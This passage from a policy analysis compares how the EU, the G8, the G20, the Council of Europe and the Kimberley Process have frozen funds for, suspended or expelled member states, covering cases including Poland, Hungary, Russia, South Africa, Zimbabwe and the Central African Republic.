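### Poland and the speed of release

The EU had frozen far more money for Poland, €137 billion, while Law and Justice was in power. That government adopted some remedial measures before Donald Tusk's government replaced it in December 2023. In 2024 the Commission released the money based on those measures and the reform plan it also cited when it ended the Article 7 case.

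Much of that plan was never carried out. Tusk lacked the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution, and two successive presidents aligned with Law and Justice obstructed his laws. The body that oversees the appointment of judges remains unreformed, although the EU's Court of Justice considers it unlawfully established. It oversaw the appointment of about a third of serving judges and 60% of those on the supreme court. Maurice argues that the EU gave up its leverage by paying everything at once. It could legally freeze the money again, but this would be politically difficult with Tusk still in office.

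In *Unfreezing EU Funds Without Melting the Rule of Law* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Morijn and Scheppele argue that the Commission unfroze Poland's funds too quickly and so lost any leverage over the people blocking reform. For Hungary, they wanted the EU to pay only once new laws had been passed and were being applied.

It is less clear that a longer freeze would have helped in Poland. The presidents and judges allied with the previous government were blocking reform, and they had little reason to mind if Tusk failed to secure the money. They might even have welcomed it. The government that wanted reform would have lost the funds because of its opponents' obstruction. Maurice acknowledges this danger and proposes paying in phases to avoid it. The EU and the government would agree on a binding plan, and the EU would release part of the money after each verified reform. Where the government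 lacked the votes for a reform, the EU could adjust the milestone. Under Morijn and Scheppele's stricter rule, a reforming government that could not get its laws past a hostile president would receive nothing for them.

Others wanted to move faster. Freund notes that Manfred Weber, who leads the European People's Party, called for the release of Hungary's funds before officials had counted all the votes. A reply to Morijn and Scheppele, *Three Readings of One Decision*, questions whether stricter procedures can take political judgment out of such decisions. This is a fair point, since someone still has to decide how much reform is enough. But publishing the criteria in advance, as Maurice also recommends, would make it easier to see when the Commission had departed from them.

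The European Policy Centre's *Hungary gets EU cash* calls the May 2026 deal probably necessary in the short term, because of the August deadline, but warns that the Commission risked repeating the mistake it made with Poland. So far the Commission has been stricter with Hungary. It released the €4.2 billion after Hungary had changed its laws, and the recovery payment depends on the Commission checking each milestone. Magyar also had a two-thirds majority, so he could pass reforms that Tusk could not.

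It will take longer to establish whether the new laws work in practice. In a July report, the Commission still found few prosecutions and final judgments for high-level corruption in Hungary. The recovery fund closes at the end of 2026, and Hungary's first request was also its last, so there will be no later instalment to withhold if the laws prove ineffective.

A longer freeze also does more harm to people who did nothing wrong. CEPS (2026) suggests that the EU redirect suspended funds to municipalities, civil society and independent institutions in the same country. If this worked, it would reduce the harm to citizens while still denying the government the money, and it might make other governments more willing to impose a freeze. But the government could try to obstruct the payments, and it would lose less politically if voters still got their new schools and roads.

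### Writing enforcement into accession treaties

Marović and Barbullushi want the EU to settle these questions before it admits more members. Each new accession treaty would provide for monitoring after entry and tie the country's EU funding to specific milestones. If the Commission found that courts, prosecutors or the media had lost their independence, the Council could vote by qualified majority to restrict the country's funding or its access to areas such as Schengen, but the country would keep its full vote.

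The proposal is well timed, since the EU would secure lasting conditions while its leverage is strongest. It would also not need a separate reform of the EU's treaties, because all members have to ratify an accession treaty anyway.

The precedents are less encouraging than the brief suggests. The brief's clearest example is Article 36 of Croatia's accession terms, under which the Commission kept monitoring Croatia after it had signed the treaty and could recommend delaying its entry. Croatia made late reforms, but while it was still outside the EU. After it joined in 2013, reforms that unlocked money went ahead, while those on media independence and political appointments slowed or stalled. This supports using money as leverage after entry, though mainly for reforms that governments do not find too threatening.

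The new clauses would also bind only new members. Marović and Barbullushi reject any second-class membership, but Montenegro or Albania could reasonably object to penalties that France or Hungary would not face. A majority of governments would still have to vote for each penalty. CEPS names uneven and politically cautious enforcement as a main weakness of the present system, and governments may hesitate to punish new members too.

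## Russia and the G8: exclusion from an informal club

The G8 was a yearly meeting of the leaders of the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Russia, with EU officials attending. Unlike the EU, which can press a member through its treaties, court and budget, the G8 had no charter, permanent secretariat or budget, and no rules for joining or leaving. The country that chaired the group each year hosted the summit and drew up the guest list. In March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine, the other seven countries stopped meeting with it.

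### Why Russia got a seat

The G7 brought together large, rich democracies. Russia joined its summits in stages during the 1990s and became a full member in 1998. In 1997 Russia's economy was about three-fifths the size of Canada's, the smallest of the seven. Three months after its first summit as a full member, Russia defaulted on its domestic debt.

Western leaders admitted Russia for political reasons. They wanted to strengthen President Boris Yeltsin against communist and nationalist opponents, and to make it easier for him to accept NATO's expansion into central Europe. The finance ministers of the other seven countries continued to meet without Russia.

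Russia therefore received its seat largely before it had met the conditions, which left the seven with little to withhold if reform stalled. They also let a serious breach pass in August 2008, when Russia sent troops into Georgia and recognised two breakaway regions as independent. The G7's foreign ministers condemned the recognition, but Russia attended the next summit as usual, and Vladimir Putin may have concluded that its place was safe.

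### The Hague Declaration

On 2 March 2014, as Russian troops took control of Crimea, the G7 leaders suspended preparations for the G8 summit that Russia was due to host in Sochi in June. On 12 March they warned of further action if Russia annexed Crimea, and the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has catalogued this warning as a commitment. Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March.

The G7 leaders met in The Hague on 24 March and announced in *The Hague Declaration* (2014) that they would not go to Sochi, would meet as seven in Brussels instead, and had told their foreign ministers to skip a meeting in Moscow in April. They suspended their own participation in the G8, which left Russia as its only participant, but did not formally suspend or expel Russia. Eunews quotes Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, as saying that there was currently no G8, "not as summit nor as format".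 SPERI's *The end of the G8*, a blog post from a research institute at the University of Sheffield, argues that the seven had in effect expelled Russia.

Russia could not block its exclusion because the other seven members did not need its consent. They acted within six days of the annexation of Crimea, far faster than EU governments have moved under Article 7.

The suspension was to last until Russia "changes course" and the G8 could again have a "meaningful discussion". The leaders also called on Russia to respect Ukraine's territorial integrity, begin talks with its government and accept international mediation, but they did not specify which of these steps would end the suspension. Leaving this vague probably helped them agree quickly. It also gave Moscow little reason to take any particular step, unlike the 27 "super milestones" that the EU later set for Hungary.

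Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, replied that the G8 was an informal club without membership cards, so no one could expel a member, according to BNE's *No one can kick Russia out of G8*. He was formally right, because the G8 had no treaty to provide for expulsion, as the Council of Europe did when it expelled Russia in 2022. But without a treaty, Russia also had no right to make the other members attend. In 2017 Russian officials said that Russia would not return.

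### What Russia lost and what it kept

Russia lost its seat, the status that came with it and the chance to host the other leaders at Sochi. It kept its UN Security Council veto and its place in the G20, a larger group that includes China, India and Brazil. It also kept its access to individual leaders. The Brussels summit ended on 5 June 2014, and by the end of the next day Putin had met the British, French and German leaders in France, around the anniversary of the D-Day landings.

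Lavrov said he saw "no great tragedy" if the G8 did not meet, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *No 'great tragedy' if Russia expelled from G8*, and BNE's report agrees that Moscow did not really care. This is hard to verify, because a government that has lost something it wanted has good reason to deny wanting it. At least some Russians did care. The SPERI post describes a Moscow conference planned to mark Russia's hosting of the G20 in 2013 and the G8 in 2014.

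Still, the loss was small compared with what Putin stood to gain. Under the inequality c < p × s × L, even the certainty of losing the seat (p = s = 1) could have deterred him only if he valued the seat more than Crimea, which he almost certainly did not.

### The sanctions of 2014

Russia lost trade and credit because of economic sanctions, not because of its exclusion from the G8. In a separate paragraph of the Hague Declaration, the leaders recalled the sanctions they had already imposed on individuals and organisations, and threatened wider ones against whole sectors of the Russian economy. Most of the wider sanctions followed in July, after Russian-backed separatists shot down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine. They restricted Russian state banks' access to Western capital and Russia's access to arms and oil technology. The price of oil also fell by more than half between June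 2014 and January 2015, which would have hurt Russia even without sanctions.

The sanctions also had a clearer condition attached. In March 2015 EU leaders tied the end of their sectoral sanctions to full implementation of the Minsk agreements, a set of ceasefire deals for eastern Ukraine. If Western pressure restrained Russia there at any point, the sanctions are a much more likely cause than Russia's exclusion from the G8. The exclusion may have helped indirectly by giving the other seven members a place to plan sanctions without Russia, but they could have done that elsewhere.

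### Did the exclusion fail?

The exclusion can be called a failure because Russia still holds Crimea and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Its defenders can answer that it was meant to show that annexation was unacceptable and to keep the group able to act. The Hague Declaration supports both readings. The leaders wrote that Russia had "a clear choice to make", which sounds like an attempt to change its behaviour, but also that its actions were inconsistent with the beliefs that had brought the group together.

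Exclusion failed to change Russia's behaviour. The warning of 12 March had already failed, as Putin annexed Crimea six days later. But that warning mentioned only "further action", so it was not a clear test of the threat to exclude Russia.

Excluding Russia was a weaker signal of the other seven members' resolve than sanctions that hurt their own exporters, because they lost very little by skipping a summit.

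The better argument for excluding Russia is that it preserved the group's ability to act. Russia stayed in the G20, and at the 2022 summit in Bali the G20 leaders could agree only that "most members" strongly condemned the war in Ukraine. At the June 2026 summit in Evian, France, the leaders of the G7 (2026) agreed to send Ukraine more air defences and long-range weapons and to strengthen sanctions on Russian oil and gas. They could not have adopted that text by consensus if Putin had been taking part. PISM's *G7 summit in France* (2026), an analysis from a Polish research institute, concludes that the G7 has lost influence but can still coordinate measures such as sanctions on Russian energy.

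Removing Russia did not guarantee agreement among the remaining seven. According to *G7 Leaders Back Ukraine, Plan Greater Pressure on Russia* (2026), a Reuters report published by Chronicle.lu, the unity at Evian was notable because Donald Trump's administration had at times been hard to persuade. Instead of excluding Russia, the seven could have kept the G8 for show and made the important decisions among themselves, as their finance ministers had always done. The exclusion seems to have been moderately useful to the seven but to have had almost no effect on the fate of Crimea.

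### Calls to readmit Russia

The exclusion did not bind later leaders, and Trump called for Russia's return at the summits of 2018 and 2019. In 2020, when the United States was due to host, he proposed inviting Putin. Britain and Canada objected to readmitting Russia, and the summit never took place because of the pandemic.

In November 2025 Trump's administration drew up a 28-point plan to end the war in Ukraine, which Axios published in *Trump's full 28-point Ukraine-Russia peace plan* (2025). The plan invited Russia to rejoin the G8, and the United States would have recognised Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as de facto Russian. Russia would have regained its seat while keeping the territory whose seizure had led to its exclusion. On paper the seat would have been revocable, since Russia would lose the benefits of the deal if it invaded Ukraine again. But Trump could not promise the seat alone.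 *The Unfinished Plan for Peace in Ukraine*, published by the American think tank CSIS, points out that the plan assigned roles to the G8 and others who still had to agree to them.

Russia was still outside the group in early December 2026. The leaders' statement on Ukraine at Evian did not mention readmission, and Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, described the G7 as "liberal democracies with developed economies", which would rule Russia out. Trump continued to disagree. According to Vedomosti's *Трамп* (2026), he told Axios in June that keeping Russia in the G8 would have avoided the crisis in Ukraine. Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026) reported that in November he called the G8 a more powerful format than the G7.

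His claim about the crisis gets the order of events wrong for 2014, because Russia was still a G8 member in good standing when it annexed Crimea. The claim could in principle be true of the 2022 invasion, but Putin had many other channels to Western leaders in the months before it, and he used them.

The United States is due to host the G7 in 2027 under the usual rotation. Trump could then invite Putin without holding a vote, and the other leaders could only try to dissuade him or stay away.

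### Russia and South Africa in the G20

The G20 is about as informal as the G8 was, but attempts to bar Russia from it failed. In 2014 Australia, that year's host, considered keeping Putin away from the Brisbane summit. The foreign ministers of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa replied that no member could determine the group's character alone, and Putin attended. In 2022 President Joe Biden said Russia should be out of the G20. Western governments pressed Indonesia, the host, not to invite Putin, as 洪 (2026) recalls in *俄羅斯一面感謝川普邀請返回G20峰會 一面質疑華府阻止南非與會*, a report for a Taiwanese news site. Indonesia invited him anyway, and he sent Lavrov.

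Western governments could have stayed away from the G20, as they did from the G8. But after leaving the G8, the seven still had a working group of their own. If they had left the G20, they would have lost a forum they shared with China, India and Brazil, and Russia would have stayed in the group with the remaining members.

In 2026 the host itself, the United States, wanted to exclude South Africa. It had boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, and that December the American secretary of state, Rubio (2025), announced in *America Welcomes a New G20* that it would not invite South Africa to any G20 meeting during its presidency. He accused the South African government of sabotaging negotiations and of racism towards white Afrikaners, though eNCA, a South African broadcaster, called the claims of deliberate discrimination unfounded. He also invited Poland to take its "rightful place" in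 the group.

South Africa answered much as Lavrov had in 2014. In *President Cyril Ramaphosa Notes US statement on South Africa's G20 Participation* (2025), the South African Presidency insisted that the country was a member in its own right, at the behest of all the other members. Several other members objected to the exclusion, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, publicly urged the United States to invite South Africa. Lavrov said that a host had no right to choose which members attend, although his own government had welcomed an American invitation for Putin, as Meduza's *Kremlin welcomes U.S. invitation for Putin to attend December G20 summit* (2026) reported. None of the objectors could overrule the host. At the end of October, the list for the Miami summit of 14 and 15 December still left out South Africa and included Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa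 From G20 Invites* (2026).

| Summit | Who wanted the exclusion | Position of the host | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G8, Sochi, 2014 | The seven other members | Russia was the host | The seven met in Brussels without Russia |
| G20, Brisbane, 2014 | Some Western governments | Considered it, then invited Putin | Putin attended |
| G20, Bali, 2022 | The United States and European governments | Refused | Lavrov attended |
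| G20, Miami, 2026 | The United States | The United States was the host | No invitation for South Africa |

The host prevailed in all three G20 cases. A host can therefore exclude a country easily, but the exclusion lasts only as long as the host's presidency. Rubio promised South Africa a seat once it had made the "tough decisions" needed to fix its system, a condition about as vague as the one in the Hague Declaration. South Africa had little reason to meet it, because Britain takes over the presidency in 2027. In October South Africa's ambassador in Washington, Roelf Meyer, said that his country had moved on and was already talking to the British, according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026).

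## Russia and the Council of Europe: from lost votes to expulsion

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU, whose 46 members include every EU state. Russia belonged to it from 1996 until March 2022. Unlike the G8 seat Russia lost in 2014, membership let ordinary Russians take their own government to an international court.

That court is the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. It decides complaints, mostly from individuals, that a state has broken the European Convention on Human Rights, and it can award compensation. The Committee of Ministers, where each member's foreign minister or a deputy has one vote, then checks whether the state has paid and fixed the underlying problem. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) consists of 2 to 18 national parliamentarians from each country. It elects the Court's judges and the organisation's secretary general,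 but it cannot pass laws.

### Why the organisation admitted Russia

Russia applied in 1992. Two years later, lawyers the Assembly had consulted reported that Russian law did not meet the organisation's standards. In February 1995 the Assembly halted the application because of Russia's war in Chechnya. It resumed work that September, and in January 1996 it backed admission by 164 votes to 35, with 15 abstentions, although the war continued.

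Supporters of admitting Russia argued that it would be easier to influence from inside, with its courts answerable to Strasbourg, and that a refusal would help the communists and nationalists in that summer's presidential election. Few claimed that Russia was ready. In return for admission, Russia promised, among other things, to ratify the Convention within a year and abolish the death penalty within three. It ratified the Convention in 1998, and it stopped carrying out executions but never abolished the death penalty in law. By the time Russia missed these deadlines, the organisation had already admitted it and could no longer use the threat of refusal as leverage.

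### Two ways to punish a member

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's founding treaty, the 1949 Statute, requires every member to accept the rule of law and respect human rights. If a member seriously violates Article 3, Article 8 lets the Committee of Ministers suspend its right to be represented, ask it to withdraw and, if it refuses, end its membership. These decisions require two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. When all 47 members at the time voted, 32 votes were enough, so a single ally could not block sanctions against a state, as one could for Hungary or Poland under the EU's Article 7. Article 9 also lets the Committee suspend a state that has not paid its contribution.

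The Statute gives the Assembly no power to punish a state, but the Assembly checks the credentials of each national delegation. In *With or Without You*, Steininger (2021) traces how it turned this formality into a sanction. Under rules from 2000, thirty members from at least five delegations could challenge a delegation on the ground that its country had seriously violated the organisation's principles. The Assembly could then reject the delegation or accept it with fewer rights. Either way, the country kept its seat on the Committee of Ministers.

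Checking credentials worked well on small matters. When Ireland and Malta sent all-male delegations in 2004, the Assembly withheld their voting rights until they included women, which was easy for both governments to do.

### Greece in 1969

Before 2022, the Committee came closest to expelling a member in the case of Greece, where army officers had seized power in 1967. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and later the Netherlands brought a case under the Convention. In January 1969 the Assembly called for expulsion, and in May the Committee gave the regime until December to return to democracy. That October the press obtained a 1,200-page report by the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the Court did. The Commission had found widespread and severe abuses. According to Steininger, the publicity swayed even West Germany and Britain, which had been reluctant to expel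 Greece. On 12 December, at the meeting where the Committee was due to vote, the Greek foreign minister announced that his country was leaving.

Steininger counts this as a success because the Council kept its authority and Greece later regained full membership. But the threat of expulsion did not restore democracy. The regime lasted until July 1974, more than four years after it left the Council, and fell because of a disastrous coup it had backed in Cyprus. By leaving before the vote, the regime also avoided the humiliation of losing it.

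### Chechnya, Crimea and the unpaid contributions

The Assembly first punished Russia in April 2000, when it took away the delegation's votes over abuses in the second Chechen war. It also urged the Committee of Ministers to start suspending Russia under Article 8 unless there was rapid progress, but the Committee did not. In January 2001 the Assembly gave the votes back, although the war continued.

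In April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the Assembly voted by 145 to 21, with 22 abstentions, to suspend the Russian delegation's voting rights until the end of the year. It also barred the Russians from its leading bodies and from observing elections. The Assembly wanted to keep talking to Russia, so it did not reject the delegation outright, but the Russians walked out anyway. The Assembly kept the restrictions in 2015, and from 2016 Russia did not submit a delegation.

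On 30 June 2017 Russia's foreign ministry announced that it would stop paying its contribution until the Assembly restored the delegation's rights fully and unconditionally. Russia was one of the five largest contributors, paying about €33 million a year, or around 7% of the budget. Steininger describes the result as a severe budget crisis. The Committee could have suspended Russia under Article 9 but never did. Steininger suggests that it may have feared Russia would leave.

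A first attempt at compromise, which would have made it harder to restrict a delegation's rights, failed in autumn 2018. Critics from Ukraine, Georgia and the Baltic states called it appeasement. In May 2019 the Committee declared that it would welcome delegations from all members at the Assembly's June session, which was due to elect a secretary general and several judges. On 25 June the Assembly voted by 118 to 62, with 10 abstentions, to give up its power to suspend a delegation's right to vote, speak or sit on its bodies. The next day it accepted the Russian delegation by 116 to 62, with 15 abstentions. Russia resumed its payments without having conceded anything on Crimea.

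### The joint procedure of 2020

As part of the compromise, the ministers promised a new procedure that would stop the Assembly and the Committee from acting separately. The Assembly approved it on 29 January 2020 by 109 votes to 24, with 30 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *New procedure in response to serious violations of Council of Europe values*. The Committee adopted it a week later.

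The Committee, the Assembly or the secretary general can start the procedure. For the Assembly to do so, a fifth of its members, from at least 15 countries and three political groups, must sign a motion. The motion then needs two-thirds of the votes cast and the support of at least a third of all members. PACE's *Complementary joint procedure between the Committee of Ministers and the Parliamentary Assembly* (2020) sets out what follows:

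- Within four weeks, leaders of all three bodies visit the country.
- If the problem remains, the secretary general has eight weeks to draw up a road map of reforms with deadlines.
- The country has nine months to carry out the road map.
- If nothing improves, the Committee takes a decision under Article 8.

Unlike the sanctions of 2014, the road map would tell a government exactly what it had to do. But its stated aim was to avoid sanctions, and governments still had to be willing to start the procedure. Steininger would have preferred an automatic trigger, such as a state's refusal to carry out certain judgments. Ukrainian critics made the more basic complaint that the new rules left out Russia's existing violations in Crimea and eastern Ukraine, as Sydorenko argued in *Russia's occupation of Crimea, Donbas war not "serious violations"*.

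In January 2021, after the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, some members of the Assembly challenged the Russian delegation again. Petr Tolstoi, one of the Russian delegates, threatened another walkout, and the Assembly accepted the delegation without penalties and without using the procedure.

### The expulsion of March 2022

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Committee bypassed the new procedure and invoked Article 8. The next day it suspended Russia's right to be represented, with 42 of the 47 members in favour, according to *Russia in the Council of Europe*. On 10 March it asked the Assembly for an opinion on further measures.

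Russia gave notice of withdrawal on 15 March, while the Assembly was still debating. That evening the Assembly unanimously concluded that Russia could no longer be a member. Agence Europe's *Russian Federation officially excluded* recounts that the organisation's leaders then announced they would proceed under Article 8 alone, and that they brought the Committee's meeting forward by a day. The Committee expelled Russia on 16 March.

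Like Greece, Russia had tried to leave before it could be expelled. But under the Statute, a withdrawal notified in March takes effect only at the end of the year. The Committee could therefore still expel Russia, though Buscemi notes in *Outcasting the Aggressor* that it is unclear whether anyone treated the notice as valid.

Only 19 days passed between suspension and expulsion. The Committee waited until 2022 because most governments had been unwilling to use Article 8, which had been available under the same voting rule in 2000 and 2014. Once they were willing, they could act within a day because no member had a veto. Article 8 was also a poor deterrent, since Russia had seen the organisation leave it unused through two wars and an annexation.

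### What expulsion cost

Some of Russia's obligations continued after its expulsion. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)3 on legal and financial consequences of the cessation of membership* (2022) confirmed that Russia would remain a party to the Convention until 16 September 2022. The Court can still rule on anything Russia did before that date, and Russia must carry out the judgments and pay its arrears. But nobody can complain to the Court about what Russia has done since then, including in occupied Ukraine.

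Russia had also announced that it intended to leave the Convention, which requires six months' notice, so Russians would probably have lost the Court's protection at around the same time even without the expulsion.

Russia also stopped cooperating on older cases. According to The Insider, an independent Russian news site, Russia told the Court on 28 March 2022 that it would not comply with judgments issued after 16 March, and it has not replied to the Court since. The figures below come from the Council of Europe's *19th Annual Report of the Committee of Ministers 2025*. The Committee closes a case when it accepts that the state has done what the judgment required.

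| Year | Russian cases closed | Russian cases outstanding at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 261 | 1,573 |
| 2017 | 254 | 1,689 |
| 2018 | 385 | 1,585 |
| 2019 | 162 | 1,663 |
| 2020 | 92 | 1,789 |
| 2021 | 133 | 1,942 |
| 2022 | 3 | 2,352 |
| 2023 | 0 | 2,566 |
| 2024 | 0 | 2,867 |
| 2025 | 0 | 3,025 |

By the end of 2025 Russia owed more than €3 billion in compensation, but most of this debt did not result from its expulsion. The Court's awards from 2022 to 2025 come to about €284 million, less than a tenth of the total. In 2014 the Court awarded about €1.9 billion to the shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the Russian state had broken up. Russia, then still a member, refused to pay.

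The European Court of Human Rights kept ruling on Russian cases. In July 2025 it held Russia responsible for shooting down the Malaysian airliner in 2014 and for a pattern of abuses in Ukraine up to September 2022. It ordered Russia to free unlawfully held detainees and to help return children taken from Ukraine. Another judgment, described in PILA's *European Court of Human Rights* (2026), covered 139 complaints from organisations linked to Navalny, his family and his associates. The Court delivered 156 judgments on Russia in 2025 and found at least one violation in 153 of them, according to its fact sheet *Russia* (2026).

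In September 2022 the Court had about 15,800 Russian complaints unrelated to armed conflict. It worked through nearly all of them, but on 7 July 2026 it dropped the last 879 without deciding whether Russia had violated anyone's rights. More than 1,500 people and organisations had brought them, according to *We Are Outraged by the ECHR’s Decision to Strike Out 879 Applications* (2026), a statement by the Russian human rights group Memorial. The judges cited Russia's refusal to cooperate and the resources they needed for complaints against the 46 remaining members. They kept about 5,850 complaints connected to Russia's wars and could reopen the dropped ones if Russia ever returned.

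Amnesty International's *Russia* (2026) calls on the Court to reverse the decision. Lawyers for the applicants disagree about how much the decision matters in practice. In Meduza's *Europe’s human rights court drops 879 Russian complaints* (2026), Maxim Olenichev points out that a judgment documents abuses, supports asylum claims and creates a debt that grows with interest. A colleague still working in Russia replies that they have never seen a judgment decide an asylum case, but also finds the Court's retreat deeply disappointing.

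### Was the 2019 compromise worth it?

The main argument for readmitting Russia's delegation in 2019 was that Russians would otherwise lose access to the European Court of Human Rights. Many Russian human rights activists made this argument, and Germany's government also wanted Russia to stay. Opponents replied that the Assembly had met Russia's public demand after Russia withheld its contributions, and that other governments would learn to withhold theirs too.

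The strength of the first argument depends on what the Court achieved in Russia. Vadim Prokhorov, another of the lawyers Meduza interviewed, says that Russia responded to important judgments in the early 2000s, when it wanted to look like a European state, but only paid compensation in Putin's later years. The Committee's figures also give little sign that returning to the Assembly made Russia more cooperative. The Committee closed an average of 300 Russian cases a year from 2016 to 2018, during the boycott, and about 113 a year in 2020 and 2021. These totals are a rough guide, because most of the cases repeated problems the Court had already identified, and the Committee can close many of those at once.

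Still, compensation is worth having. Russia's staying in the Convention also allowed the Court to rule on the first seven months of the full-scale invasion in 2022, a benefit few people could have foreseen in 2019. The Court's findings may matter if Ukraine's allies ever use frozen Russian assets to compensate victims.

The charge of yielding to financial pressure is partly right. Split evenly among the other 46 members, Russia's contribution would have cost each about €700,000 a year, which they could have found. Russia's more powerful threat was to leave, which would have ended its citizens' access to the Court. An organisation that exists to protect people's rights finds that threat hard to dismiss, and the Assembly had little to bargain with in return. Moscow spent years trying to get its votes in the Assembly back, but it valued its seats there, like its G8 seat, far less than Crimea.

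The compromise was probably defensible as a way to keep the Court open to Russians. The worse mistake was to give up the Assembly's power to suspend votes before the joint procedure existed, and to get nothing from Russia in return except money it already owed.

### Azerbaijan and Georgia

After the 2019 change, the Assembly could still reject a whole delegation. In January 2024 it refused to accept Azerbaijan's delegation, by 76 votes to 10 with 4 abstentions. Four months earlier Azerbaijan had taken Nagorno-Karabakh by force, and more than 100,000 ethnic Armenians had fled. Azerbaijan had also refused visits from the Assembly's investigators. Before the vote, the Azerbaijani delegation announced that it was leaving.

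A year later, after a disputed election and police violence against protesters in Georgia, the Assembly accepted the Georgian delegation but restricted its role and called for a new election. Georgia's ruling party pulled the delegation out the same day. Neither government lost its seat on the Committee of Ministers, and Azerbaijanis and Georgians could still take their governments to the Court.

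## The Kimberley Process: suspension where every member has a veto

In the Kimberley Process, unlike the Council of Europe, any member can block a suspension, including the member accused. The Kimberley Process is an agreement among governments to keep conflict diamonds, which rebel groups sell to pay for wars, out of the legal trade. It took effect in January 2003, after campaigners such as the British group Global Witness showed how diamonds financed rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone. It now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, because the EU and its members count as one, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026).

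### Certificates, visits and consensus

Each participating government issues a certificate for every shipment of rough (uncut) diamonds that leaves its territory, guaranteeing that it contains no conflict diamonds. The *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), the founding document as annexed to EU law, requires the importing government to demand this certificate and bars participants from trading rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. Joining is a voluntary political commitment, according to IMPACT's *A Guide to the Kimberly Process* (2013), but many governments passed laws to carry it out.

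Exclusion should therefore hurt far more than losing a seat at the G8. An excluded country loses all its legal buyers, since nearly every country that mines, trades or cuts diamonds takes part. India alone cuts and polishes more than 90% of the world's diamonds, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026).

Governments check on each other through peer review visits. *Paddles for Kimberley* (Smillie, 2010), a critique by a former insider, describes the usual team as three government officials, one person from the industry and one from civil society. Teams visit each country for about three days roughly once every three years, and only with its consent. The quality of the reviews varied. A nine-member team in Guinea spent less than two hours outside the capital, and a team in Ghana missed conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire that UN investigators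 later found.

The founding document has no clause on suspension. Participants must decide by consensus, and if they cannot, the chair is to "conduct consultations". A draft from August 2001 would have allowed a majority vote when consensus failed, but the negotiators could not agree on a voting procedure. They did not define consensus either, and some governments took it to mean unanimity, with no exception for the accused state like the one in the EU's Article 7.

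### Congo and Venezuela

In 2003 the participants checked whether every country that had signed up had the necessary laws. They removed nine that did not, including Brazil and Norway, which later rejoined. The participants disliked the word "expulsion", so they said a country had been "dropped from the list".

The Republic of Congo was the first serious case. By 2004 it was exporting far more diamonds than it could mine or had officially imported, which suggested that traders were using it to obtain certificates for smuggled stones. The Canadian chair persuaded President Denis Sassou-Nguesso to accept a review, and in May the reviewers surveyed the mining areas from the air. They could not account for the exports. In July the chair removed Congo by written notice, and its legal diamond exports stopped. Congo had to commission an independent survey of its diamond deposits and meet other conditions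 before the scheme readmitted it in November 2007.

Congo's case is the best example of exclusion working as intended. The evidence was strong, the conditions were specific, and Congo had little to sell without a certificate, since its trade depended on certifying stones mined elsewhere. It was also a minor producer, so other countries lost little by cutting it off.

Venezuela stopped issuing certificates in 2005, but its miners kept selling diamonds abroad. The other participants did not send a team until October 2008, and the government kept it away from the mines. That November Venezuela announced it would "self-suspend" and halt production and trade for at least two years. The others accepted this, but within months the state had renewed the leases of five mining cooperatives. Smillie wrote in 2010 that all of Venezuela's diamonds were reaching the world market illegally. Suspension could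 hardly deter a government whose miners were already selling without certificates.

| Country | Measure | Effect on legal exports | End of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | Suspended after a coup, 2003 | Stopped for about two months | June 2003 |
| Lebanon | Removed in April 2004 for lack of a law | Stopped | 2005 |
| Republic of Congo | Removed in July 2004 | Stopped | November 2007 |
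| Venezuela | Stepped aside in November 2008 | Had already stopped in 2005 | 2016 |
| Zimbabwe | Controls on the Marange fields from November 2009, no suspension | Restricted from Marange only | November 2011 |
| Central African Republic | Suspended in May 2013 | Stopped, then allowed from some zones | November 2024 |

Côte d'Ivoire is missing from the table because the UN Security Council banned its diamonds from 2005 to 2014, so the ban did not depend on consensus in the Kimberley Process.

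### Zimbabwe's Marange fields

Thousands of people went to dig for diamonds at Marange, in eastern Zimbabwe, after a large find in 2006. In 2008 the army drove them out and killed many of them. The killers were government soldiers, not rebels, so the stones did not meet the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds. Zimbabwe's critics had to argue instead that the country had lost control of smuggling and so no longer met the scheme's minimum standards.

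A review team visited Zimbabwe in mid-2009. South Africa and other neighbours opposed a suspension, and that November the participants settled for a work plan under which a monitor had to approve exports from Marange. According to Smillie, the monitor's instructions left out almost all the disputed subjects. Zimbabwe's other mines kept exporting, and dealers in Manica, just across the border in Mozambique, bought smuggled Marange stones.

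The consensus rule also worked against Zimbabwe, because Western governments could refuse to approve exports from Marange just as Zimbabwe's allies could prevent a suspension. The monitor allowed two supervised sales in 2010, after which the participants could not agree on any more. In June 2011 the chair, from the Democratic Republic of Congo, announced that exports could resume, over the objections of the United States, the EU and Canada. That November the participants agreed to let Marange mines export under continued monitoring.

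The two years of restrictions delayed some sales and probably lowered the price of Marange stones, but they did little to hold anyone accountable for the killings, which were why most people outside the industry cared about the case.

### The ban on Central African diamonds

The scheme first suspended the Central African Republic in 2003, after François Bozizé seized power. His rebels had exploited diamonds on their way to the capital. Once he was president, they were no longer rebels, and Beevor (2024) points out in *A Blunt Tool for a Delicate Task* that their stones therefore stopped being conflict diamonds. Bozizé promised to keep conflict diamonds out of the country's exports, and the scheme readmitted the country in June.

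In March 2013 a rebel coalition called Séléka overthrew Bozizé. The Kimberley Process suspended the country in May and extended the suspension in 2014 after learning that diamonds had still left the country. This time governments could agree, probably because the new rulers had few friends and the country produced only a small share of the world's diamonds.

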